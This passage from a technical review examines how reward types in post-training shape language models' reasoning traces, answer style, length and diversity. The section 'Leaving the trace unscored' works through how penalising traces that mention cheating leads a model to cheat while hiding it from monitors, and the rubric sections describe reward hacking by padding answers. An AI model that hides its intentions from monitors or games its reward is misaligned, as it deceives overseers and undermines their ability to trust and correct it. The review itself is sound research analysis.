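All three RLVR traces ended with the right answer. So did a Gemma trace that gave a girl named Lily 100 friends instead of the 50 in the problem, then added 20 to get the correct total of 120.

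To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace off at ten points and had three other small models guess the result from the fragment, without seeing the problem. Llama's and Gemma's traces were less legible after RLVR than after SFT, even at similar accuracy, while Qwen's were about equally legible after both. The base Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, so the researchers conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new kinds of task.

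That conclusion rests on three models and one dataset, and the models differ in other ways besides how new the task was to them. The measure also captures more than readability, since a trace in plain English scores badly if the decisive step comes only at the end.

The training runs did not all drift in the same direction. Copies of Llama or Gemma from other runs also guessed less accurately from RLVR traces than from SFT traces. A monitor trained on the same problems may therefore still have trouble following the reasoning of the model it monitors.

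### Backtracking and the meaning of "wait"

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the final result encourages a model to try one branch after another, backtrack and correct itself, but their baseline shows little sign of this. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics for 250 steps with a plain correctness reward, after SFT on other models' reasoning traces. Average output grew only from 22,600 to 23,400 tokens, and the text remained about as predictable to the starting model. The SFT examples had probably already taught the model most of its backtracking.

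Their alternative first trains the model to judge whether given solutions are correct, then trains it to solve problems with the same correctness reward as the baseline. During the second stage, words such as "but", "however" and "wait" became less frequent. By the end, the model's average output on mathematics was 14,800 tokens, compared with 22,400 for a model trained only to judge, and its accuracy was 3.7 points above the baseline's. A correctness reward can therefore reduce or increase backtracking, depending on the policy training starts from.

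Even where "wait" is common, it need not express doubt. A model chooses each token in light of the ones before it, so writing "wait" makes a recheck more likely to follow. Suppose the first attempt is right 70% of the time, and rechecking repairs half of the wrong results but spoils 5% of the right ones. Always rechecking then gives

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%

In this example, the reward favors "wait" after every first attempt, even those that are almost certainly right, so the word no longer distinguishes sure results from doubtful ones. "Maybe" could work the same way, by introducing another approach to try.

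One trace in Duo and colleagues' paper fits this account. Asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the baseline model finds the answer, checks it, considers several alternatives that the problem rules out, and twice writes "I think" about a result it has already confirmed. But a single easy problem proves little. The word counts don't settle the matter either, because they don't compare traces where the first attempt was right with those where it was wrong, and neither word list includes "maybe".

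### From the trace to the final answer

R1-Zero's final answers contained only the result, so they could not pick up the style of its traces. For R1, DeepSeek had a language model write fuller solutions as SFT examples and instructed it to be clean and concise and to avoid colloquial language. If R1 gives a brisk answer after a musing trace, that is because it was trained on those examples. The polar-coordinates output shows the same difference in style, with no "I think" in the final answer.

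Models also follow restrictions on the wording of their final output more often than restrictions on the wording of their trace. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests by OpenAI and university researchers in which models had to follow such instructions, for example by reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Most of the 13 or so models succeeded in under 10% of their traces, but they controlled their final outputs 38% to 69% of the time. RLVR reduced control over the trace by more than a factor of ten. The tests suggest that the two kinds of text can change separately, though they did not measure whether habits spread from the trace to the answer.

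Shared parameters could still carry a habit from the reasoning into the final answer, as they may have carried the goblins beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Some users complain that Anthropic's Claude models write in a clipped style, which Sullivan and Koller treat as drift. Their example is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They don't show that a correctness reward produced this style. A direct test would count hedges and backtracking words separately in traces and final answers, before and after RLVR, but neither *JudgeRLVR* nor the drift experiments did this.

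### Leaving the trace unscored

A developer could fight drift by rewarding traces that look clear and well behaved, but some developers avoid this because they use the trace to monitor the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if an intention to cheat appears in its trace.

Suppose passing a check earns a reward of 1, and honest work passes 40% of the time while cheating passes 90% of the time. If the trace isn't scored, cheating earns 0.9 on average whether or not the trace mentions it, so the reward gives the model no reason to hide it. Now suppose a grader subtracts 1 whenever the trace mentions cheating. Cheating that the trace mentions now earns −0.1 on average and honest work still earns 0.4, but cheating that the trace doesn't mention still earns 0.9, so the model gets the most reward by cheating and keeping it out of the trace.

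OpenAI aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, but it disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the trace would make it less useful for monitoring. R1's language reward applies a mild form of this pressure, since it counts words and ignores their meaning. The safety reward model that evaluated R1's traces is closer to the kind of grading OpenAI tries to avoid.

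An unscored trace can still become hard to monitor if its language drifts. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages within otherwise valid traces. The models did considerably worse when Jose removed those passages, which suggests that the passages were helping them reach the result.

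## Changing only the reward, and combining the two kinds

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompts, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, multi-subject questions or chat. Every run used the same PPO recipe, without a KL penalty, and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

A program checked the mathematics answers. For the multi-subject questions, a small language model compared the result with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it found no result. The preference reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown a mild length bias in the PiKa test.

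### The same prompts with different rewards

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Median AlpacaEval answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% | 668 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% | 434–440 |
| Mathematics | Preference | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% | 400 |
| Multi-subject | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% | 434–440 |
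| Multi-subject | Preference | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% | 528 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Preference | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% | 665 |
| Chat | Preference | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% | 729 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates over GPT-4 Turbo. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates over an older GPT-4 on 500 prompts, without length control. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged both.

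On the mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the preference reward model lowered the MATH500 score by 1 point and raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4. On the multi-subject prompts, the same change raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when answers to the prompts can differ in more than their result. Good answers to a question about business or history may differ more than correct solutions to a competition problem, which tend to look alike.

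Changing the prompts also increases the gain from changing the reward. Compared with using the verifier on mathematics, changing only the reward adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and changing only the prompts to multi-subject questions adds 5.2. Changing both adds 17.9, which is 8.3 more than the two separate gains combined.

Comparing the verifier on mathematics with the preference reward model on chat would therefore be misleading. The gap is 31.3 points, but changing only the reward, with the mathematics prompts held fixed, accounts for just 4.4 of them. The other 26.9 come from switching to chat prompts while keeping the same preference reward model. Those points still depend on the preference reward, since a verifier could not have scored the chat answers.

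Yin and colleagues trained only one configuration twice, and its two AlpacaEval scores differed by 1.5 points. A 4.4-point difference from single runs would be weak evidence on its own, but the preference reward also beat the verifier on the mathematics prompts with other models, by 3.5 points with Qwen3-8B-Base and by 6.6 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The verifier runs also raised AlpacaEval scores from 4.3% to about 30% or more. Much of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. The base model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% for the model trained with a verifier on mathematics. The Llama model, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, gained far less from a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to about 23%, compared with 35.1% after training on chat with the preference reward model.

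### Length, style control and the judges

Training with the preference reward model led to both the shortest and the longest answers among the trained models, 400 tokens after training on mathematics and 729 after training on chat. Whether a preference reward lengthens answers therefore depends on the training prompts. Both verifier runs reduced the median answer length by about a third from the base model's.

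On MATH500, median lengths stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, close to the base model's 466. Liu and colleagues attributed part of the length growth under GRPO to dividing by answer length. This PPO recipe weights every token equally, so the result is consistent with their explanation. But the runs were also short, at 60 rounds of sampling and updating, and the models did not write separate reasoning traces.

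Arena-Hard offers style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of length and markdown formatting from win rates. It lowered the chat-trained model's score from 79.4% to 77.0% and the verifier-trained mathematics model's score from 64.2% to 62.8%. The gap shrank only from 15.2 points to 14.2, so length and formatting explain little of it. The adjustment does not cover tone, so a judge's preference for warm, confident or flattering wording would still affect the scores.

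Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the answers again to test whether the result depended on the judge. The order stayed the same, but the scores fell. The chat-trained model won 21.9% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and the mathematics model 8.9%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between the two models narrowed from 1.31 points to 1.05 on AlpacaEval and from 0.77 to 0.33 on Arena-Hard. Some of the original gap may therefore have reflected the first judge's preferences.

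Both judges are language models, and they may share preferences with the reward model. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, such judges favored flattery much more than people did. No people rated the answers in this experiment, so the results are good evidence only that a preference reward on open-ended prompts produces answers that model judges prefer, at least for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody counted hedges or measured warmth, so how those answers sound is still unknown.

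### Why the mathematics scores were so similar

Training on chat with the preference reward model raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% reached with the verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may encode aspects of correctness.

Another possibility is that almost any reinforcement learning would have helped this base model use skills it already had. Training with a verifier on mathematics raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts brought the score to 83.5%, and 5,000 prompts did no better. AlpacaEval scores, however, kept rising with more chat prompts, from 34.8% with 1,000 to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. Training on the larger sets also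 ran for more steps, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

Yin and colleagues argue that the models reasoned better, citing a drop in reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of problems to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. But their rules counted degenerate outputs, such as a repeated phrase, as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement could come from models repeating themselves less.

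The verifier-trained mathematics model kept a small lead on the hardest problems, averaging 14.3% across three years of the AIME competition, compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained model. That lead might grow with longer training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, so similar results after 60 iterations do not show that a preference reward could have replaced R1-Zero's verifier.

### Mixing the rewards or using them in turn

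A developer who wants both kinds of gain can mix the prompts in one run or train in two stages. Yin and colleagues tried both methods.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: preference reward on mathematics and chat | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Mixed: verifier on mathematics, preference reward on chat | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
| Verifier on mathematics, then preference reward on chat | 83.2% | 14.7% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
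| Verifier on multi-subject questions, then preference reward on chat | 80.0% | 14.2% | 50.1% | 81.6% |
| Preference reward on chat, then verifier on mathematics | 80.4% | 13.2% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Preference reward on chat, then verifier on multi-subject questions | 79.6% | 12.2% | 60.4% | 78.7% |

The first two rows use the same prompts and differ only in how the mathematics half is rewarded. Using the verifier raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5, with no real change on Arena-Hard.

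Mixing two rewards also requires a common scale. In PPO, the training signal depends on the difference between an answer's reward and the reward a second network predicted for it. If two chat answers differ by 10 points while a right and a wrong solution differ by 1, the chat prompts dominate the updates. Yin and colleagues divided the preference scores by 20, which would shrink that 10-point difference to 0.5. They report results for only this divisor, and a different one might have raised the mathematics scores and lowered the AlpacaEval score, or the reverse. GRPO would largely avoid the problem, because it rescales the rewards within each prompt's group of answers.

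In the two-stage runs, models scored better on each kind of test when the matching reward came first. Starting with the verifier gave the best mathematics scores, including the highest MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, while starting with the preference reward gave higher AlpacaEval scores. Arena-Hard, however, stayed near 80% in all four runs. Each row is a single run, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

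A verifier stage can preserve much of what a model learned in a preference stage. After chat training, a second stage on mathematics lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2% to 52.2%, but one on multi-subject questions lowered it only to 60.4%. The verifier never scored a chat answer in either case, so the changes must have come through parameters shared by all kinds of answer. Competition mathematics may be further from ordinary conversation than the multi-subject questions are, which could explain the larger drop. The second stage had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its chat-trained version, and adding one might have preserved more.

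### The last stage of DeepSeek-R1

R1's final stage of reinforcement learning combined verifiable rewards on reasoning prompts with preference rewards on general prompts. It lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included the general prompts and their preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score through shortcuts.

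The "human preferences" in this stage came from DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of answers four times, in random order. The developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers comparable across the dataset to limit length bias.

| | First reasoning stage, before → after | Final stage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% → 74.0% | 78.1% → 79.8% |
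| AlpacaEval | 50.1% → 55.8% | 62.1% → 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0% → 73.2% | 75.6% → 92.3% |

The earlier stage rewarded reasoning and mostly improved reasoning. The final stage raised the two conversational scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points but changed the AIME score little. This pattern fits the results of Yin and colleagues, though the training here was at a much larger scale.

DeepSeek did not report a version of the final stage without preference rewards, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain they caused. There is also reason to discount the Arena-Hard score, because the benchmark's own instructions shaped the preferences that the reward model learned. DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which includes instructions to favor helpful, relevant and concise answers.

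### A reasoning trace with a preference reward

R1's final stage gave each kind of reward its own prompts. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, instead took the reasoning trace from RLVR and the scorer from RLHF. Their method, RLMT (reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking), has the policy write a trace z and then a final answer y. Training maximizes

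E[ r(x, y) ], averaged over sampled pairs (z, y)

where r is a preference reward model's score for the final answer alone.

For every model with a trace, the researchers trained a counterpart without one. They first trained both to imitate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 6,000 prompts, with or without a simulated trace, and then trained both with GRPO on 7,500 real user requests. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks.

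| Starting model | Without a trace: after SFT → after GRPO | With a trace: after SFT → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 11.5 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 18.8 → 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 19.4 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 39.2 |

The preference reward added between 14.7 and 25.0 points for models that wrote no reasoning trace. Models that wrote one finished another 3.3 to 8.2 points ahead. Most of the improvement in chat therefore came from training against the reward model.

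After training, Llama-3.1-8B also wrote longer traces, in which it listed the constraints in a request and revised its plans. A preference reward can thus lengthen traces too, if longer traces lead to answers that score higher. The training lowered some scores on other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally scored 28.2 on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions precisely. After training, it scored 20.1 with a trace and 17.0 without one.

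Bhaskar and colleagues also report that their models beat several mathematics-trained reasoning models by 10 to 25 points on chat and creative writing. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward, because other teams trained those models with different data and methods.

### Rubrics

In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own list of criteria, and a language model checks each criterion separately. Rubrics lie between the two kinds of reward. Like a verifier, the checker gives yes-or-no verdicts, but the criteria can concern matters with no single right answer, including tone. One medical rubric asks for "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand". When every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is

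reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. When GPT-OSS-120B, an accurate checker, scored the answers, the medical model's average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. With GPT-4o-mini, a less accurate checker, medical answers became 4.1 times as long.

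The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require something to be absent, such as false statements. An extra sentence can earn credit by meeting another presence criterion, and it risks losing credit mainly on the absence criteria, which carry little weight.

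A rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require the answer to include something and one that forbids false statements. A short, accurate answer that meets four of the nine also meets the tenth, so it earns 0.5. A longer answer that meets seven but includes a false claim earns 0.7, so training favors it. If the ban on false statements had half of the total weight, the short answer would earn 0.72 and the long one 0.39.

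In the medical run with the accurate checker, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight after training, up from 27.6%, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When answers to the same prompt grew longer during training, they tended to meet more presence criteria (correlation 0.53), but length was unrelated to scores on the absence criteria.

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers. The trained model met 60.4% of the rubric criteria that explicitly required one, up from 25.6% before training. Its answers sounded more cautious, but it may not have become better at judging when caution was warranted.

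A panel of three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The panel's average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 show what had changed.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
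| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for the comparison without a rubric probably widened the gap, because the judges had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions do not explain the lower factual rating, although that rating also came from other language models.

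Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between presence criteria and length correlational. They did not train a model on reweighted rubrics, which would test the link directly. They also evaluated the trained model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more balanced rubrics. Its answers grew less there (from 2,067 to 3,444 characters), and its overall rating fell by only 0.24. They say these smaller effects are consistent with the better balance. But the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't have shaped its answers. The different prompts are a more likely cause.

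A more accurate checker reduced a separate problem, credit for criteria that an answer did not meet. In the medical run, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at each checkpoint, from 39% to 65% over training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely implied the required statement. The model trained with the more accurate checker still wrote answers that the panel liked less than the original model's, because accurate checking does not add criteria that the rubric lacks.

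### Rewards taken from a reference answer

Some developers check an open-ended answer against a good example. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write reference answers and break each one into parts that simple programs could look for. The reward during training was the average of a content score and a style score, and no language model was needed to grade the answers.

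For the content score, GPT-4o-mini lists the reference's key points and picks short keywords for each. A program then finds those keywords in the new answer and in the reference, keeping their order and any repeats. For each key point, the score is

longest matching sequence of keywords / length of the longer keyword list

where the sequence must keep the same order but may skip items. If the reference mentions fever, rest, fluids and doctor, an answer that mentions fever, fluids, rest and doctor has a matching sequence of three and scores 0.75. An answer that goes through the original four in order and then repeats them all has a matching sequence of four in a list of eight, so it scores 0.5.

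Dividing by the longer list discourages padding. Jiang and colleagues also tested a reward equal to the percentage of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, which would have given both of those answers a 1. With this reward, the policy learned to include more keywords by writing excessively long answers, and its average score on five open-ended benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method. The presence-heavy rubrics failed in a similar way, because there too extra text could raise the score and seldom lowered it.

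The style score comes from small Python programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check measurable features of the reference, such as its length and markdown formatting. Removing this score lowered the average to 28.3. With the full reward, answers lengthened early in training, then shortened and levelled off. The model trained against the Skywork reward model kept producing longer answers and averaged 28.8.

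Jiang and colleagues also combined their reward with an ordinary verifier, using Qwen2.5-3B-Base and 10,000 prompts in each run.

| Training | Mathematics average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Verifier on mathematics only | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Reference-based reward on open-ended prompts only | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half verifier, half reference-based reward | 51.9 | 30.7 |
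| Half verifier, half preference reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The mixture with reference-based rewards scored as well as the mathematics-only run on mathematics and nearly as well as the open-ended run on open-ended prompts. As in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training a base model with a verifier on mathematics alone greatly improved its open-ended score, but the score stayed well below that of a run that rewarded open-ended answers directly.

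This reward can keep a response's length and formatting close to those of a chosen example, which neither a plain verifier nor a preference reward model does. It controls tone much less, although Jiang and colleagues say the content score captures tone implicitly. A sympathetic reply and a brusque one would earn the same reward if they used the same keywords and passed the same style checks. The sympathetic reply would earn more only if GPT-4o-mini had written a sympathetic reference and then chosen some of its kind words as keywords.

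## Style measured after each stage of training

Yin and colleagues compared their runs mainly by benchmark scores, which show little about how answers sound. Other researchers measure the text itself, using models whose developers publish a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these checkpoints for its Tülu and OLMo models, so anyone can download the base model and the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions, give them all the same prompts, and see at which stage a habit appears.

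Checkpoints of one model share an architecture and pretraining, unlike finished models from different companies. But comparing stages doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because each stage also uses its own data and starts from the model the previous stage produced.

### Openings, closings and formatting

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are on 25 features, including length, vocabulary, grammar, emotion and formatting. Two of the other features are formulaic openings, such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question", and formulaic closings, which are offers or sign-offs such as "I hope this helps".

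The researchers first compared 18 chat models on 279 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke or for ideas for an easy dinner.

| Feature | Two answers from the same model | Two answers from different models |
|---|---|---|
| Only one has a formulaic opening | 6.8% of pairs | 32.4% |
| Only one has a formulaic closing | 10.0% | 30.4% |
| Only one uses headers | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| Only one uses a list | 7.2% | 16.1% |
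| Only one uses bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% |
| Difference in length (characters) | 486 | 1,511 |

Models differ in whether they greet the user, and each is fairly consistent. Readers may not care much about this. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of form. They gave higher ratings to pairs that matched in their use of lists (correlation 0.59), but their ratings were unrelated to whether the answers matched in having a formulaic opening (−0.01).

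To find out when such habits arise, Qiu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of training, using 263 prompts and at least 30 answers per prompt from each checkpoint. Many of the differences in openings, closings, headers and vocabulary were already pronounced after SFT. By the end of RLVR, the two models differed more in openings, closings and headers than after SFT, but less in how densely they used lists. Their difference in vocabulary richness grew with DPO and shrank with RLVR.

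Meanwhile, the two models' answers became more similar in content. The distance between their text embeddings fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine tenths of the drop occurred during DPO.

These figures measure the gap between OLMo and Tülu, and a wider gap does not mean that both models greet users more often. Suppose both models open with a greeting in 10% of answers. If we pick one answer from each, exactly one of the two will have a greeting 18% of the time. If OLMo's rate rises to 60% and Tülu's stays at 10%, this will happen 58% of the time. But if both rates rise to 50%, it will happen 50% of the time, even though the two models greet users equally often.

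Openings and closings did not converge along with content, which is still evidence against the idea that preference training pushes every model towards one ideal manner. Across five families of open models, the distance between finished models also grew from the 2024 releases to the 2026 ones, by 85% for openings and 169% for closings. Those releases differ in size, data and much else, so the trend has many possible causes, including developers' deliberate choices about how their models should greet people.

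The finding that these conventions emerge during SFT depends on comparing the trained models with the base models, which Qiu and colleagues treat only as a reference point. A base model does not reliably answer a bare question, so they put three example questions and answers before each prompt, either with the original markdown or with it removed. A base model tends to copy the style of its examples, so if they go straight to the answer, it probably will too, whatever it might have done otherwise. When the examples had no formatting, the researchers also had to discard 18% to 24% of the base models' answers, in most cases a much larger share than for the trained checkpoints. It is therefore safer to conclude that the habits were present by the end of SFT than that SFT created them.

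### Fiction from four OLMo checkpoints

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how each stage of training changes the fiction a model writes. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a human-written story, collected five continuations from each, and compared them with the author's ending. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), a set of workshop pieces written to prompts (230) and StoryStar, a self-publishing site (100).

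Their measure of theme starts with an embedding of each sentence. The distance between neighboring sentences is the size of one step in the story's subject matter, and

unevenness = standard deviation of the steps / average step

Four steps of 1.1 have an unevenness of 0. Steps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 have the same average but an unevenness of 0.16, because the story stays close to its subject and then jumps. To measure emotion, the researchers used a classifier that gave each sentence one label. To measure style, they used embeddings that capture how a text is written and ignore its content. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

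| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from human level | – | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
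| Distance from human style | – | 0.245 | 0.406 | 0.532 | 0.516 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model's steps were more alike than the human authors' but slightly longer on average (1.167 against 1.133), so the model was not simply writing more cautiously.

Li and colleagues' figures show that RLVR did not narrow variation on every measure, contrary to their claim that each successive stage does. Unevenness of theme was the same after RLVR as after DPO, and variation in style between stories rose slightly, by more than the margin of error. The five continuations of the same opening also became a little more varied in style. Only the emotional measures kept moving in the same direction, by 2 points or less. These small changes give little support to the researchers' suggestion that pressure from verifiable rewards may favor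 conventional fiction.

The paper also overstates how far emotion ends up from the human level. It reports that conflict, surprise and neutrality are all further from that level after RLVR than in the base model, but the table shows this only for neutral sentences, which went from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 above. Conflict moved closer, from 26.7 points above to 12.3 below. On conflict and surprise combined, the SFT checkpoint came closest to the human authors, at 36.6% of sentences against their 41.0%, and DPO then lowered the figure to 22.0%. The final model expressed other emotions slightly more often than the human text did, with sadness or loss in 10.9% of sentences against 8.6%, and fear or anxiety in 10.3% against 8.0%.

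The stage that appears responsible for the drop in unevenness also depends on the story. For the workshop stories, the base model matched the human unevenness of 0.098, SFT lowered it to 0.080, and it stayed there through the later stages. For *New Yorker* stories cut at the 40% mark, the largest drop came at DPO, from 0.098 to 0.082. When the same stories were cut at 90%, the base model had the lowest unevenness, at 0.075 compared with 0.078 for each later checkpoint.

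Training also moved the model's style closer to that of the workshop writers, from a distance of 0.088 in the base model to 0.018 after RLVR, while its distance from *New Yorker* style roughly doubled. The three collections' human writers had different styles, but after RLVR the model continued all three collections in nearly the same one. "Flattening" therefore means that the model converged on one style, which resembles amateur fiction more than literary fiction.

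In three other model families, the finished models wrote fewer sentences expressing conflict or surprise than their base models for all three collections. These comparisons included no intermediate checkpoints, so they support the direction of the change but not its timing. Li and colleagues also did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat.

### Variety among answers to the same prompt

Sampling several answers to the same prompt shows whether training has left a model with one way of answering or several. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Their main measure is the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, which is 0 if all 16 have the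 same meaning.

OLMo 3 is useful here because its developers trained the same base model along several routes. They trained the Think models to write reasoning traces, using about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and the Instruct models to answer directly, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. In the six RL-Zero runs, the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. The researchers removed reasoning traces before measuring diversity.

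| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

Both full routes ended with similar diversity but lost it at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SFT data, since examples from only two models teach a narrow range of answers. The reasoning format was not the cause, because diversity did not recover when they made the Think models answer without a reasoning trace. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 18% in that test.

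The comparison is less direct than the table suggests, because the Instruct route started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That model had already lost 62% of its diversity, and further SFT on the broader data reduced the loss to 38%. So SFT reduced diversity with one set of examples and increased it with another, although some of the recovery may come from further training itself, rather than the broader data.

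On creative-writing prompts, the final Think model told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied words. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while diversity of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The RLVR stage had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, making word sequences more uniform on nearly all tasks, even where meanings became slightly more varied in the Think models.

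Some lost diversity is an improvement, because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. To separate this from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of correct answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

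### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero runs kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and nearly all of it on creative-writing prompts, so a correctness reward seems to have little effect on diversity. This fits the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, in which a correctness reward preserves the mix of styles among correct answers.

But the RL-Zero models kept the base model's range partly because they still wrote much as it did, and a run that barely changes a model will preserve its variety whatever the reward. On school mathematics, they answered 49% to 61% of problems correctly in a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. In creative writing, a language model judge picked their stories over the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the Think and Instruct models' stories.

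A correctness reward can considerably reduce the diversity of a model's output on the kind of task it rewards. On the same school mathematics problems, the RLVR stage of the Instruct route removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, the largest loss on any task at any stage after SFT. The average loss across 15 tasks was only 5%, because most of those tasks were unlike the problems used in RLVR training.

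In OLMo 3, the term RLVR may also cover more than correctness checks. Separate RL-Zero runs trained on code, mathematics, instruction following and general requests. Checks on instruction following can reward formatting directly, and many general requests have no single correct answer. If a language model scored the answers to those general requests, and if the Instruct route included similar prompts, the last stage of that route contained some preference training. A change in greetings or headers at that stage would then be weak evidence about correctness rewards.

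### Fixed order, unequal amounts and different prompts

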